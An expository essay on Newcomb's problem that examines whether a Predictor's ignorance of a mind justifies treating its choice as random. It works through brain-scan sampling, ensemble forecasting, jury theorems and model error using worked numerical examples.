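# Does a Predictor's Ignorance of a Mind Justify Treating Its Choice as Random?

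## The two boxes, the Predictor and two meanings of "random"

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. A Predictor forecasts a Participant's choice and acts on the forecast before the Participant chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Most writing since then is about what the Participant should do, but the Predictor has a difficulty too. Nobody knows everything about another person's mind, so the Predictor has to represent the unknown part somehow, and one option is to treat it as random.

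The Participant faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The Participant may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The Predictor has already examined the Participant and forecast the choice, then put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing or left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The Participant knows all of this except the forecast, and can no longer change what the boxes contain.

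| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The statistician Radford Neal works through the problem in detail. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, measures the Predictor's skill by an accuracy, R, which is the probability that the forecast matches the choice. R has to be the same among people who take one box and among people who take both. Without that requirement a Predictor could look good for no reason. Suppose 95 of every 100 Participants take both boxes. A Predictor who forecast two-boxing every time would be right in 95% of cases, with no insight into anybody, and would be wrong about every single one-boxer. Writing A₁ and A₂ for taking one box or two, and S₁ and S₂ for the matching forecasts, the requirement is

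Pr(S₁ | A₁) = Pr(S₂ | A₂) = R.

Another condition is that, given the choice they make, nothing Participants know about themselves should lead them to think the Predictor more or less reliable in their own case. Neal shows how this condition can fail with a story from other philosophers, in which the Predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so the Predictor's good record with other people is no longer a guide to her own case.

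### One box or two

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent picks the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The agent therefore weights each payoff by its probability given the act:

V(one box) = R × $1,000,000

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000 = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

At R = 0.9 these come to $900,000 and $101,000, so one-boxing wins easily. It wins whenever 2,000,000 × R is greater than 1,001,000, or R is above 0.5005. This threshold depends on the ratio between the prizes, and would be 0.55 if the opaque box could hold only ten times as much as the transparent one.

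Many readers of *Scientific American* did the same calculation in the 1970s. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Martin Gardner let Nozick, who had read their letters, write the magazine's mathematics column. Of the first 148 people who tried to resolve the problem, 89 favored taking one box and 37 taking both.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the act with the best expected effects. Taking a box cannot affect a forecast that the Predictor has already made. If q is the Participant's probability that the million is in the opaque box, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is $1,000 better for every value of q, so decision theorists say that it dominates. R does not enter the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the split as one between auspiciousness and efficacy,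 since one-boxing is a sign that the million is there, while two-boxing gains the Participant an extra $1,000.

Nozick supported the causal side with a case about a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a tendency toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing baseball would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice cannot change who his father was.

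Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, hold that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. The one-boxer assumes that the Predictor sets the probability of each forecast given each choice, while the two-boxer assumes that the choice is independent of the forecast. These assumptions are generally incompatible. Neal objects that assuming independence removes the Predictor's skill, which is the only thing that makes the problem interesting. This objection seems right, since a forecast can be informative about a choice even if the choice has no effect on the forecast.

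For a Predictor with limited equipment, the most important fact is that the 0.5005 threshold is so low. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and thought the problem needed a Predictor who was almost certain to be right. Neal expects that many people would still take only one box at 0.6, as EDT recommends. So the two theories can disagree even when the Predictor is wrong four times in ten. Calling the choice in those four cases partly random could mean two different things.

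### A coin already tossed

The statistician David Spiegelhalter describes a demonstration of the difference in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. He holds up a coin and asks for the probability of heads, and people happily answer 50–50. He then flips the coin, peeks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly give the same answer, even though the coin has landed and there is "no randomness left—just your ignorance". Statisticians call uncertainty about the coming flip aleatory (chance) and uncertainty about the covered coin epistemic (ignorance).

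David Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) gives a more exact account of chance, which it separates from credence, a person's degree of belief. Roughly, the chance of an event at a given time is the credence a reasonable person would have if they knew the whole history of the world up to that time and how chances depend on history. Chance in this sense does not depend on anyone's ignorance of that history.

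Chance in this sense changes with time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork. The chance of reaching the center by noon might be 42% at the start, fall to 26% by 11:30 after some bad turns, and climb to 78% by 11:45. The walker reaches the center at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%. A friend outside who has seen none of this may keep estimating the chance at 42% until noon.

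Any claim that a choice is a matter of chance must specify a time. In Newcomb's problem, the relevant time is the examination, when the Predictor collects evidence. Here, *ignorance* means uncertainty that better knowledge of the Participant's state at that time would remove, and *chance* means uncertainty that would remain even if the Predictor knew that state perfectly.

Suppose the Predictor thinks two Participants are each 60% likely to take one box. The first made a firm decision years ago, but the Predictor's scan is too blurred to show what it was. The second's choice will depend on a brain event that nothing at the time of the examination determines. A better scanner would move the first estimate close to 0% or 100% but leave the second at 60%.

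A single probability can also mix the two. In one of Lewis's examples, a person unsure of a coin's bias gives 27% credence to its chance of heads being 50%, 22% to its being 35%, and 51% to its being 80%. Their credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62%. Someone told only the 62% could not tell how much of the uncertainty was about the coin's bias and how much about the toss.

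If both meanings give the same number, the difference between them may not matter for one bet on one toss. It does matter for more than one toss, as an example that goes back to the mathematician Laplace shows. *Two faces of probability*, on the Cambridge statistics website Understanding Uncertainty, gives a version in which you know that a coin is biased but have no idea which way. A probability of one half for heads is a reasonable statement of what you believe, but it is the one value you can rule out as a description of the coin. If the coin lands on its favored side 90% of the time, two tosses will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, whereas two tosses of a fair coin agree half the time. Someone who replaced the biased coin with a fair one because their credence in heads was one half would be right about each toss taken singly but would badly underestimate the chance that two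 tosses agree.

Lewis and Spiegelhalter disagree over how much chance the everyday world contains. Lewis thought even an ordinary coin toss is a real chance process, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance. Spiegelhalter grants that there may be chance at the subatomic level but thinks it has a negligible influence on everyday events. If Spiegelhalter's view held for brains as well, nearly all of a Predictor's uncertainty would be like uncertainty about a coin that has landed but is still covered.

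### What a simulation of a mind would need

Predictors can work in many ways, such as by sorting people into types and looking up what each type has done before. Neal argues that very high accuracy, say 0.9999, would require the much more ambitious method of simulating the Participant's thoughts. The Predictor would need three things to do this.

One basis for the prediction is a measurement of the Participant's state. Nozick's Predictor is a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains before making a prediction. Neal's Predictor takes very detailed measurements of the Participant's brain and body while the Participant waits in an examination room.

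The Predictor also needs rules for how that state changes over time. Nozick's student had these too, as a theory of human psychology. With the right rules and a fast enough computer, the Predictor can simulate the Participant's deliberation ahead of time and see the result.

The last is a model of the surroundings. Neal gives the example of a Participant whose pencil lead breaks mid-calculation, which might be enough to change the choice. One of Gardner's correspondents, the physicist George Fredericks, thought this made the problem physically impossible, because the Predictor would have to know in advance about every light signal that would reach the Participant's eyes. Neal deals with this by isolating the rooms from the outside world and letting the Predictor know what is in them. This reduces the difficulty, but the Predictor must still predict events inside the rooms, such as the pencil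 lead breaking.

Present technology is far from this. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) surveys the attempt to build working computer models of whole brains. Researchers can now record from nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and from about a million neurons in the cortex of a mouse. But no method has yet captured the individual spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons send) of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Mapping the wiring is further along, but it requires preserving the brain after death and cutting it into very thin slices, so a Predictor couldn't use it on a Participant who still has to choose.

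The survey also distinguishes two meanings of "simulation", following Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). A simulation in the narrow sense matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The survey's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain. Neal means something closer to emulation, although the literature on Newcomb's problem uses the word "simulation".

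### Three ways to fail

It helps to write the choice as the output of a function:

choice = f(s, e, w)

Here s is the Participant's state at the examination, e is the state of the surroundings, f is the true set of rules, and w is the outcome of any chance events between the examination and the choice. If there are no such events, w drops out. The Predictor can go wrong in three places.

With **poor measurement**, the scan leaves a range of possible states instead of picking out s, and some of those states lead to one box and others to two. A memory that would surface at the crucial moment may already be in the Participant's head, in some detail too fine for the scanner. This is like the covered coin. A bad inventory of the deliberation room, which gets e wrong, is the same kind of mistake, and better instruments would fix either.

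**Wrong rules.** The Predictor runs a different function, g, instead of f. This is usually called model error, and it can happen even with a perfect scan. It is a real concern because, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, current models still largely leave out neuromodulation (the chemical signals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave), and nobody knows which biological details a faithful model needs. The error may also go in the same direction every time, for example by making the simulated Participant always a bit too cautious. Model error fits neither half of the coin story, because it is not ignorance of the Participant's state, and it is not chance, since somebody with the true rules would not be uncertain.

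**Real chance in the agent.** The scan is perfect and the rules are right, but w is still undetermined when the Predictor has to fill the boxes. Quantum events in the brain might cause this, if they affect decisions, and so might a Participant who decides by tossing a coin. The most any Predictor could do here is get the probabilities right.

One wrong forecast looks the same from outside in all three cases, and a failure to predict doesn't show that chance was at work. Nozick pointed out that laws could determine every event even if no one could compute them, so even a fully determined choice might be unpredictable in principle.

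Neal considers a Predictor who can neither measure nor simulate the Participant perfectly, and thinks it natural to represent the missing knowledge by putting randomness into the simulation. Each run then draws random numbers, so different runs of the same Participant can end in different choices. In the function above, this amounts to adding a w to the simulation whether or not the Participant has one. Random numbers are an obvious way to represent real chance, but it is less obvious that they can represent a blurred scan of someone whose mind is already made up, or a mistake in the rules. Whether they can may also depend on who uses the result. The Predictor wants to fill the box correctly as often as possible, an outside observer may want to know how often Participants of some kind take one box, and the Participant wants to know what to do. The question is therefore which of the three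 failures a random number in the simulation represents correctly, and for whose purposes.

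## A predictor with an imperfect brain scan

The case for using random numbers is strongest when the only error is in the measurement. Neal imagines a Predictor who simulates the same Participant several times and predicts the majority choice. If every run started from the same state and followed the same fixed rules, every run would end in the same choice, so repeating the simulation would be pointless. Random numbers let the runs differ, and Neal expects several runs to be a better guide than one. Neal does not specify where in the simulation the randomness should go, which matters a lot.

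Assume for now that the Participant's brain follows fixed rules, that the Predictor knows those rules, and that the only source of error is the scan. Suppose also that one number in the brain, the "lean", determines the choice. The Participant takes one box if the lean is above zero and both if it is below. The scanner reads the lean with some error. After combining the reading with data on other people, the Predictor has a bell curve of possible leans, centered on 0.84 with a standard deviation of 1. This curve is called the posterior, and it shows how probable the Predictor considers each possible brain state after the measurement. About 80% of the curve lies above zero, so the Predictor gives a probability of 0.8 that the Participant will take one box.

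With a single number, the Predictor could look up the 0.8 in a table. A real brain has an enormous number of relevant quantities, and nobody has a formula that turns them into a choice. The Predictor can still find the probability by sampling:

1. Draw one complete brain state at random from the posterior.
2. Run the simulation from that state, by the fixed rules, until the simulated Participant chooses.
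3. Record the choice, and repeat with a new draw.

The share of runs that end in one-boxing then estimates the probability of one-boxing given the scan. The typical error is about 4 percentage points after 100 runs and 0.4 points after 10,000.

The only random step is step 1, which picks each run's starting state, so the Predictor can use this method without assuming that anything in the Participant's brain happens by chance. Similarly, a pollster can pick respondents at random without assuming that they answer at random.

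An alternative is to run one simulation from the most likely state, with no random numbers. This works well for the bell curve, where the most likely lean is 0.84, so the simulated Participant takes one box and the forecast is right with probability 0.8. But it can go badly wrong if, for example, the scan leaves three possible states with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and only the 0.40 state leads to two-boxing. A run from the most likely state then forecasts two boxes and is right only 40% of the time, even though one-boxing has a probability of 60%. Sampling avoids this mistake because it covers all the states that fit the scan.

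### The real choice as one more run

The main argument for sampling is that it makes the real choice exchangeable with the simulated ones, meaning that their joint probability stays the same when they are reordered. The real Participant has one particular lean, and each simulated Participant has a lean drawn from the Predictor's curve. If the curve represents the evidence properly, the real lean might as well be another draw from it, as far as the Predictor can tell. Someone who shuffled the real choice in among the simulated ones could not pick it out by looking at the results.

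Weather forecasters rely on the same idea. They run a model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions and call the set of runs an ensemble. Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, call an ensemble reliable when the real weather behaves like "just another ensemble member". A forecaster can use such an ensemble without believing the atmosphere is random, because the spread between runs represents the forecaster's uncertainty about today's conditions.

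Bröcker and Kantz also point out that the members of an ensemble are independent only given the state of the forecasting system on that day. For somebody who doesn't know that state, they are merely exchangeable. If one member shows rain, the others probably will too, because the first is evidence that the observations pointed toward rain. Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable series behaves as though its members were independent given some hidden quantity. That quantity need not be a physical chance. In the Newcomb case it is the 0.8, which describes the scan and not the Participant.

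Exchangeability depends on a good posterior. A Predictor who underestimates the scanner's error will draw simulated leans from too narrow a curve, and the runs will agree more than they should. Nobody could detect this from a single Participant, who makes only one choice. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, note the same difficulty in weather forecasting. Each forecast can be compared with only one outcome, so forecasters have to assess reliability over many forecasts.

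They list what exchangeability requires of averages and correlations. Each member must have the same mean and variance as the truth, and two members must be as closely correlated with each other as a member is with the truth. For a choice between one box and two, this comes down to a pair of checks that a Predictor could make after many Participants:

- Simulated Participants should take one box as often as real ones do.
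- Two runs from the same scan should agree with each other as often as a run agrees with the real Participant.

If two runs agree with each other 90% of the time but a run matches the real choice only 70% of the time, the runs are not exchangeable with the real choice, probably because the Predictor is overconfident.

Passing such checks is weaker evidence than it looks. Dirkson and Buehner show that forecasts can pass two standard reliability tests and still be unreliable, for example when each member varies too much over the long run. The checks on the Predictor can also mislead. Suppose the scan clearly shows whether a person is cautious or impulsive, but the Predictor ignores this and every simulated Participant takes one box with probability 0.8. In reality 90% of cautious people and 70% of impulsive people take one box, and the groups are of equal size. The overall share of one-boxers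 is then 80% in both the simulations and reality. Two runs agree with each other 68% of the time. A run also agrees with the real choice 68% of the time on average, with 74% for cautious people and 62% for impulsive people. The Predictor passes both checks perfectly, although its runs use the wrong probability for every person, given what the scan shows. It could catch the error only by checking the groups separately.

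### How much several runs help

Now suppose the 0.8 is right. A Predictor who forecasts from one run is correct if the run and the Participant both end in one-boxing, or both in two-boxing:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

With three runs, the Predictor goes with the majority. Write p for the probability that a run ends in one-boxing. There are three ways for exactly two of the runs to do so, each with probability p²(1 − p), and one way for all three to do so, with probability p³. The probability q of a one-boxing majority is therefore

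q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.8 this is 0.896. The forecast is correct if the majority and the Participant match, so the accuracy is

R = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which comes to 0.738. Neal gives these formulas for Participants who randomize on purpose, where p is a probability the Participant has chosen. The arithmetic is the same when p describes a blurred scan.

As the number of runs grows, a one-boxing majority becomes almost certain, q approaches 1 and R approaches p, or 80%.

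| Number of runs | Probability of a one-boxing majority | Accuracy of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 79.3% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 80.0% |

Neal is right that several runs guide better than one, but the gains shrink quickly. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) derives the same accuracy formula for people who decide by imagining a few possibilities instead of weighing all of them, and finds that the first sample brings most of the improvement over a random guess. In the example, the first run raises accuracy from 50% to 68%, and all later runs together add only 12 points. Extra samples help most when the probability is around 0.7. Close to 0.5, even knowing p exactly helps little, and close to 1, the first sample nearly always gives the right answer.

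How many runs are enough depends on the purpose. To decide whether to fill the box, the Predictor only needs to know whether p is above or below one half. Estimating p accurately takes far more runs. Vul and colleagues mention that Bernoulli thought it would take over 25,000 samples to be "morally certain" of such a probability. An outside observer who wants to know how many of 1,000 Participants with similar scans will take one box could run a single simulation of each. About 800 of the simulated Participants would take one box, as would about 800 of the real ones, even though individual forecasts would be right only 68% of the time.

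### Why more runs cannot beat the scan

The 80% ceiling can seem surprising in light of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the jurors' votes are independent given the truth, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the jury grows. If the simulated Participants were such a jury, a Predictor could make up for a poor scanner with a big enough computer.

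This doesn't work, because all the runs use the same scan. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, analyze the equivalent problem in a courtroom. In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence, so the votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene, that hair may mislead every juror. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually less than 1.

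For example, suppose half of all scans leave a 0.8 probability of one-boxing and the other half leave 0.2. Among people who take one box, 80% have a scan that points to one-boxing and 20% have a misleading one. A single run for a one-boxer is therefore right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The same is true for two-boxers, so this Predictor meets Neal's requirement of equal accuracy in both groups. If the runs were independent given the real choice, a majority of 101 runs would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

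But the runs aren't independent in that way. Two runs for a one-boxer are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.52, whereas independent runs would both be right with probability 0.68² = 0.46, so the runs tend to be right or wrong together. For people with misleading scans, extra runs only make a wrong majority more likely. The majority of 101 runs is therefore right just under 80% of the time, and a Predictor who required 95% confidence before filling the box could never reach it by adding runs.

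This limits what repeated simulation can do for the near-perfect Predictor in Newcomb's problem. The Predictor can reach an accuracy of 0.9999 only if the scan leaves almost no doubt about what nearly every Participant will choose. Neal suspects that the scan would leave more doubt than this for some people, since a decision could depend on fine details of a memory or on the exact timing of a reaction. Repeated runs would help the Predictor identify these people, because their runs would split between one box and two, but it would have no way to improve its forecasts for them.

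### Where the randomness enters

So far, each run has drawn its random numbers once, at the start. A programmer might instead add a little random noise at every step of the simulated deliberation. This also makes runs differ and seems to represent the predictor's ignorance, but it can give a completely different answer.

Suppose a deliberation has 100 steps. Each step pushes the Participant toward one box (positive) or two (negative), and the Participant takes one box if the pushes add up to more than zero. The Predictor's best estimate is an average push of 0.1 per step, so the expected total is 10.

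Suppose first that the Participant has the same bias at every step, but the Predictor's scan measures it only to within a standard deviation of 0.1. Any error repeats at all 100 steps, so the total has a standard deviation of 100 × 0.1 = 10. The expected total is one standard deviation above zero, which on a bell curve gives a probability of 0.84 that the Participant takes one box.

If the simulation instead adds fresh noise at every step, again with a standard deviation of 0.1, positive and negative errors mostly cancel. The standard deviation of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so the total has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1. The expected total is then ten standard deviations above zero, and one-boxing is practically certain. The Predictor's confidence has risen from 84% to near certainty, even though the noise at each step is the same size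 in both simulations and the Predictor has learned nothing about the Participant.

The Predictor could repair this by making the noise ten times larger. Fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 per step gives the total a standard deviation of 10, and the probability of one-boxing returns to 0.84. This works only for deliberations of exactly 100 steps:

| Steps of deliberation | Unknown constant bias | Fresh noise, tuned to match at 100 steps |
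|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 69% |
| 100 | 84% | 84% |
| 400 | 84% | 98% |

If the bias is constant, thinking for longer never changes which way the Participant leans. With fresh noise, a simulated Participant may lean toward two boxes halfway through and then swing back. A Predictor who used the tuned noise would get the right odds for one particular choice but would be wrong about how the Participant reaches it.

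An experiment on how people sort objects into categories suggests that this mistake is a realistic concern. Vul and colleagues describe a reanalysis of data from more than 100 people who had learned to tell two categories apart and then classified seven test items. A statistical model that averaged over all the rules a person might have learned predicted almost exactly what share of people put each item in a given category. But it did poorly at predicting each person's pattern of answers across the seven items, even with an allowance for random slips. Each person seemed to have settled on one rule, or a few, and applied it throughout. Simulating people by making a fresh random draw for each answer would have matched the shares but missed the patterns. Drawing one rule for each simulated person and keeping it fixed would have done much better.

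In Neal's own example of variation between runs, some simulated Participants might become distracted at a crucial point in their thinking about decision theory. This could fall on either side of this distinction. If the distraction comes from something already present at the examination, such as tiredness, it belongs in the starting state, and the Predictor should draw it once per run. A program that tossed a coin at every step to decide whether the Participant loses concentration would treat the distraction as chance. Neal mentions this kind of variation but analyzes only Participants who randomize deliberately.

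The proposal to add randomness to the simulation is therefore sound for a poor scan if the Predictor draws random values for the unknown facts once per run and holds them fixed for as long as they stay fixed in the Participant. It should add noise at every step only for influences that vary from step to step.

### Two ways to tell ignorance from chance

One way to test whether a better scanner would help a Predictor who is 80% confident is to rerun the Participant from the same state. Suppose the real Participant has a lean of −0.3, which is well within the range the scan allows and leads to two-boxing. Anyone who restored the Participant and the room exactly would see two-boxing every time, even though 80% of the Predictor's simulated Participants take one box. If the 0.8 were a real chance, about 80 of 100 reruns would end in one-boxing.

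Nobody can do this with a person, who would remember the earlier attempt. It would be easy with some other agents, such as an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer. Neal points out that a Predictor could copy its state and run the copy in the same artificial surroundings. The Predictor can also apply the test to its simulation of the Participant, by saving one simulated brain state and running it twice. If the Participant follows fixed rules, both runs should give the same choice, and different choices would mean that the simulation contains randomness the Participant lacks.

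The other test is to improve the scan. Suppose the old scanner assigns each of 100 Participants a probability of 0.8. If the uncertainty comes from ignorance, a better scanner might assign 75 of them a probability of 0.96 and the other 25 a probability of 0.32. The average must still be 0.8 if both sets of forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability x happen in a fraction x of cases. But the Predictor can now expect to be right about 72 people in the first group and 17 in the second, or 89 out of 100 instead of 80. If the uncertainty comes from pure chance, the better scanner will still assign all 100 a probability of 0.8.

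If a better scan sharpens the forecasts and they remain calibrated, at least part of the earlier uncertainty was ignorance. Unchanged forecasts are less informative, because the uncertainty might be due to chance or the new scanner might be measuring details that don't affect the choice.

The same distinction came up in an online discussion of Newcomb's problem, when commenters asked what it could mean for a brain to take one box 99% of the time. One argued that it depends on where the other 1% comes from. If earlier causes produce the rare two-boxing, a Predictor who understands them can foresee it as well as the common one-boxing, just as anyone who knows about a fire can predict that a usually silent alarm will sound. If a random event after the examination produces it, the Predictor can't foresee it and will already have put the million in the box.

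Another commenter described a man called Alf, who has perhaps a 1% chance of taking only one box instead of both. A Predictor could be right about Alf 99% of the time by always predicting that he will take both, while a simulation that is wrong 10% of the time would do worse. So if Alf did take only one box, he would find it empty. Similarly, a weather forecaster in a desert may do better by always predicting no rain than by using a mediocre model.

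Both commenters are right, but they have different Predictors in mind. If Alf's simulation shows one-boxing, the Predictor should raise the probability of one-boxing from 1% to only about 8%:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.083

A Predictor who wants as many correct forecasts as possible will therefore still forecast two boxes. But this Predictor is wrong whenever somebody like Alf takes one box, which violates Neal's requirement of equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers. To meet that requirement with a simulation this poor, a Predictor would sometimes have to forecast the less likely choice and make more errors overall. Anyone who calls a brain "99% likely" to one-box therefore has to specify whether the 99% is an estimate from before the scan, an estimate from after it, or the probability that would remain after a perfect scan.

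### What a Participant should make of a blurred scan

The important question for the Participant is whether the Predictor knows something about the choice that the Participant doesn't. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) gives an exact answer for one case. Hoang separates the part of a player that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions, so players can be unsure what they will do. The Predictor starts from the same prior beliefs as the player and has all of the player's data and more.

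The player assigns probability p to one-boxing, and the Predictor, using the extra data, assigns it probability ω. The player doesn't know ω, but their distribution over it has variance σ² and must have mean p, since otherwise they should already have changed p. The Predictor then tosses a biased coin and puts the large prize in the opaque box with probability ω. This is the same rule as forecasting from a single run, because one run drawn from the posterior ends in one-boxing with probability ω.

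The player's choice is evidence about ω. Hoang shows that the player should expect the large prize to be there with probability

p + σ²/p after one-boxing, and

p − σ²/(1 − p) after two-boxing.

The gap between these is σ²/(p(1 − p)). With M for the large prize and K for the small one, one-boxing has the higher expected reward if and only if

K/M ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p))

The right-hand side measures how much the Predictor's extra data reveal about the choice. It is 0 if they reveal nothing and 1 if they reveal the choice completely.

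In the earlier population, half the scans gave 0.8 and half gave 0.2. A Participant who doesn't know which scan is theirs has p = 0.5 and σ² = 0.3² = 0.09, so the measure is 0.36. The million is there with probability 0.68 after one-boxing and 0.32 after two-boxing, which agrees with the 68% accuracy of a single run. One-boxing is worth $680,000 on average and two-boxing $321,000. Since K/M is only 0.001 in the standard problem, one-boxing would still have the higher average payoff with a far worse scanner. The Predictor's probabilities would only need to vary by about 1.6 percentage points either side of 50%, which corresponds to the familiar accuracy threshold of 0.5005.

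By the formula, a Predictor with no extra data has σ² = 0, so the player should take both boxes. More data can raise σ² but never lower it, so a better scanner strengthens the case for one-boxing. If the Predictor is nearly always close to certain, the player should one-box whenever the large prize exceeds the small one. Hoang's probabilities describe ignorance and would apply even in a fully deterministic universe. The theorem therefore supports using a random draw to represent a blurred scan, because the player's reasoning holds even if nothing in the player's brain is random.

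Hoang ranks acts by the expected reward given each act, as EDT does, so the theorem gives a causal decision theorist no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. The theorem also assumes that the Predictor has all of the Participant's data. This is a strong assumption, because the Participant goes on thinking after the examination and may remember a firm decision that the scanner missed. Hoang leaves open the more realistic case in which each side has data that the other lacks, but expects the same general pattern to hold.

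Within those limits, ignorance and chance can lead to opposite advice even when the Predictor's numbers are identical. Neal describes a population in which half the Participants use an unpredictable randomizing method to take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. A Predictor who can tell the groups apart perfectly is right 80% of the time, just like a Predictor with very many runs from blurred scans. But Participants who have chosen the 0.8 also know it. The Predictor has no extra data about them, σ² is zero for them, and the outcome of their random choice is no evidence about what is in the box. If the outcome is two boxes, they collect $1,001,000. A Participant with a settled but badly scanned mind cannot reason this way, because the 0.8 comes from a scan the Participant has never seen.

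## A predictor with an inaccurate model

Sampling many possible brain states helps only if the Predictor then simulates each one using the right rules. Neal's Predictor may not have those rules, since it may be unable to simulate a Participant perfectly even from a perfect scan. Random numbers help much less with this problem, as a story about fish will illustrate.

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) begins with Laplace's imaginary Demon, which knows the world's exact state and laws and can compute anything. The paper adds two apprentices who can also compute anything. The Senior Apprentice knows the laws but has only noisy observations of the present state. The Freshman Apprentice also has only noisy observations, and his version of the laws is slightly wrong.

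The apprentices have to forecast the number of fish in a pond. Write r for the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman thinks that each week's density gives the next week's by the rule

next r = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule, which the Senior knows, is

next r = (1 − ε) × 4r(1 − r) + ε × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

with ε = 0.1. The algebra simplifies nicely. If F is the Freshman's answer for next week, the true answer is F − 0.02 × F(1 − F), so his error over one week is never more than 0.005. He expects that a model this close to the truth will also give forecasts close to the truth.

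The table follows both rules from a density of exactly 0.3:

| Week | Freshman's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

The Freshman expects the pond to be nearly empty by week 10, but it is a third full. His starting data were perfect here, so a better measurement could not have helped him.

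Both apprentices try to allow for their noisy observations by spreading probability over possible starting states. Frigg and colleagues represent this with 1,024 starting points, which they move forward under each apprentice's rule. The Senior's points spread out as small differences in the starting density grow, but each follows a path the real pond might take. She can't say what the density will be in eight weeks, but her probabilities are as good as her observations allow. The Freshman's points start in the same place but move by the wrong rule, so they drift away from the real pond's density. The two sets of points overlap fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight, when the Freshman gives almost no probability to what actually happens.

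Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation from 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. At eight weeks, the Freshman's probabilities agreed with the Senior's in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, the mismatch was about as bad as in the original example, so that example was not just an unlucky start. A real forecaster has no Senior Apprentice to compare with and can't tell in which cases the model's probabilities are wrong.

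### Betting on a wrong model

The Freshman's probabilities look good at four weeks, so he opens a casino that takes bets on the density four weeks ahead. He divides the range of densities into 32 slots, and a winning bet pays the stake divided by his probability for that slot. Nine gamblers, who know nothing the Freshman doesn't, arrive with £1,000 each. Every round, each gambler bets a tenth of their money on any slot whose probability falls in a certain range, such as between 1/16 and 1/8.

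After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times the money they came with. In the 2,048 repetitions, each casino began with £1,000,000. Most went bankrupt after a few rounds, and none lasted beyond 40. The losses come from events that the Freshman wrongly thinks are very unlikely. If he gives a slot a probability of 0.01 when its true probability is 0.2, he pays out £20 on average for every £1 staked on it.

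He does better when he refuses to offer long odds. If he treats every probability below 0.05 as 0.05, only two gamblers still win money from him, and with a floor of 0.2 none do. The resulting numbers aren't probabilities, because those for an event and its opposite can add up to more than 1. For example, a floor of 0.2 leaves an event at 0.95 but raises its opposite from 0.05 to 0.2. Frigg and colleagues think that someone using a model they know is wrong should hold beliefs of this kind.

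This advice is useful to a bookmaker or an insurer, who can charge more when in doubt. A Predictor in Newcomb's problem can only fill the opaque box or leave it empty, so it can't adjust for doubt in the same way.

### How far the fish story generalizes

Frigg and colleagues distinguish the Freshman's problem, in which a model's equations have the wrong form, from an error in its parameters. Finding the right number would fix a wrong parameter, but no choice of numbers will fix equations of the wrong form. A brain simulation that leaves out a whole type of chemical signaling would have the Freshman's problem, the worse of the two.

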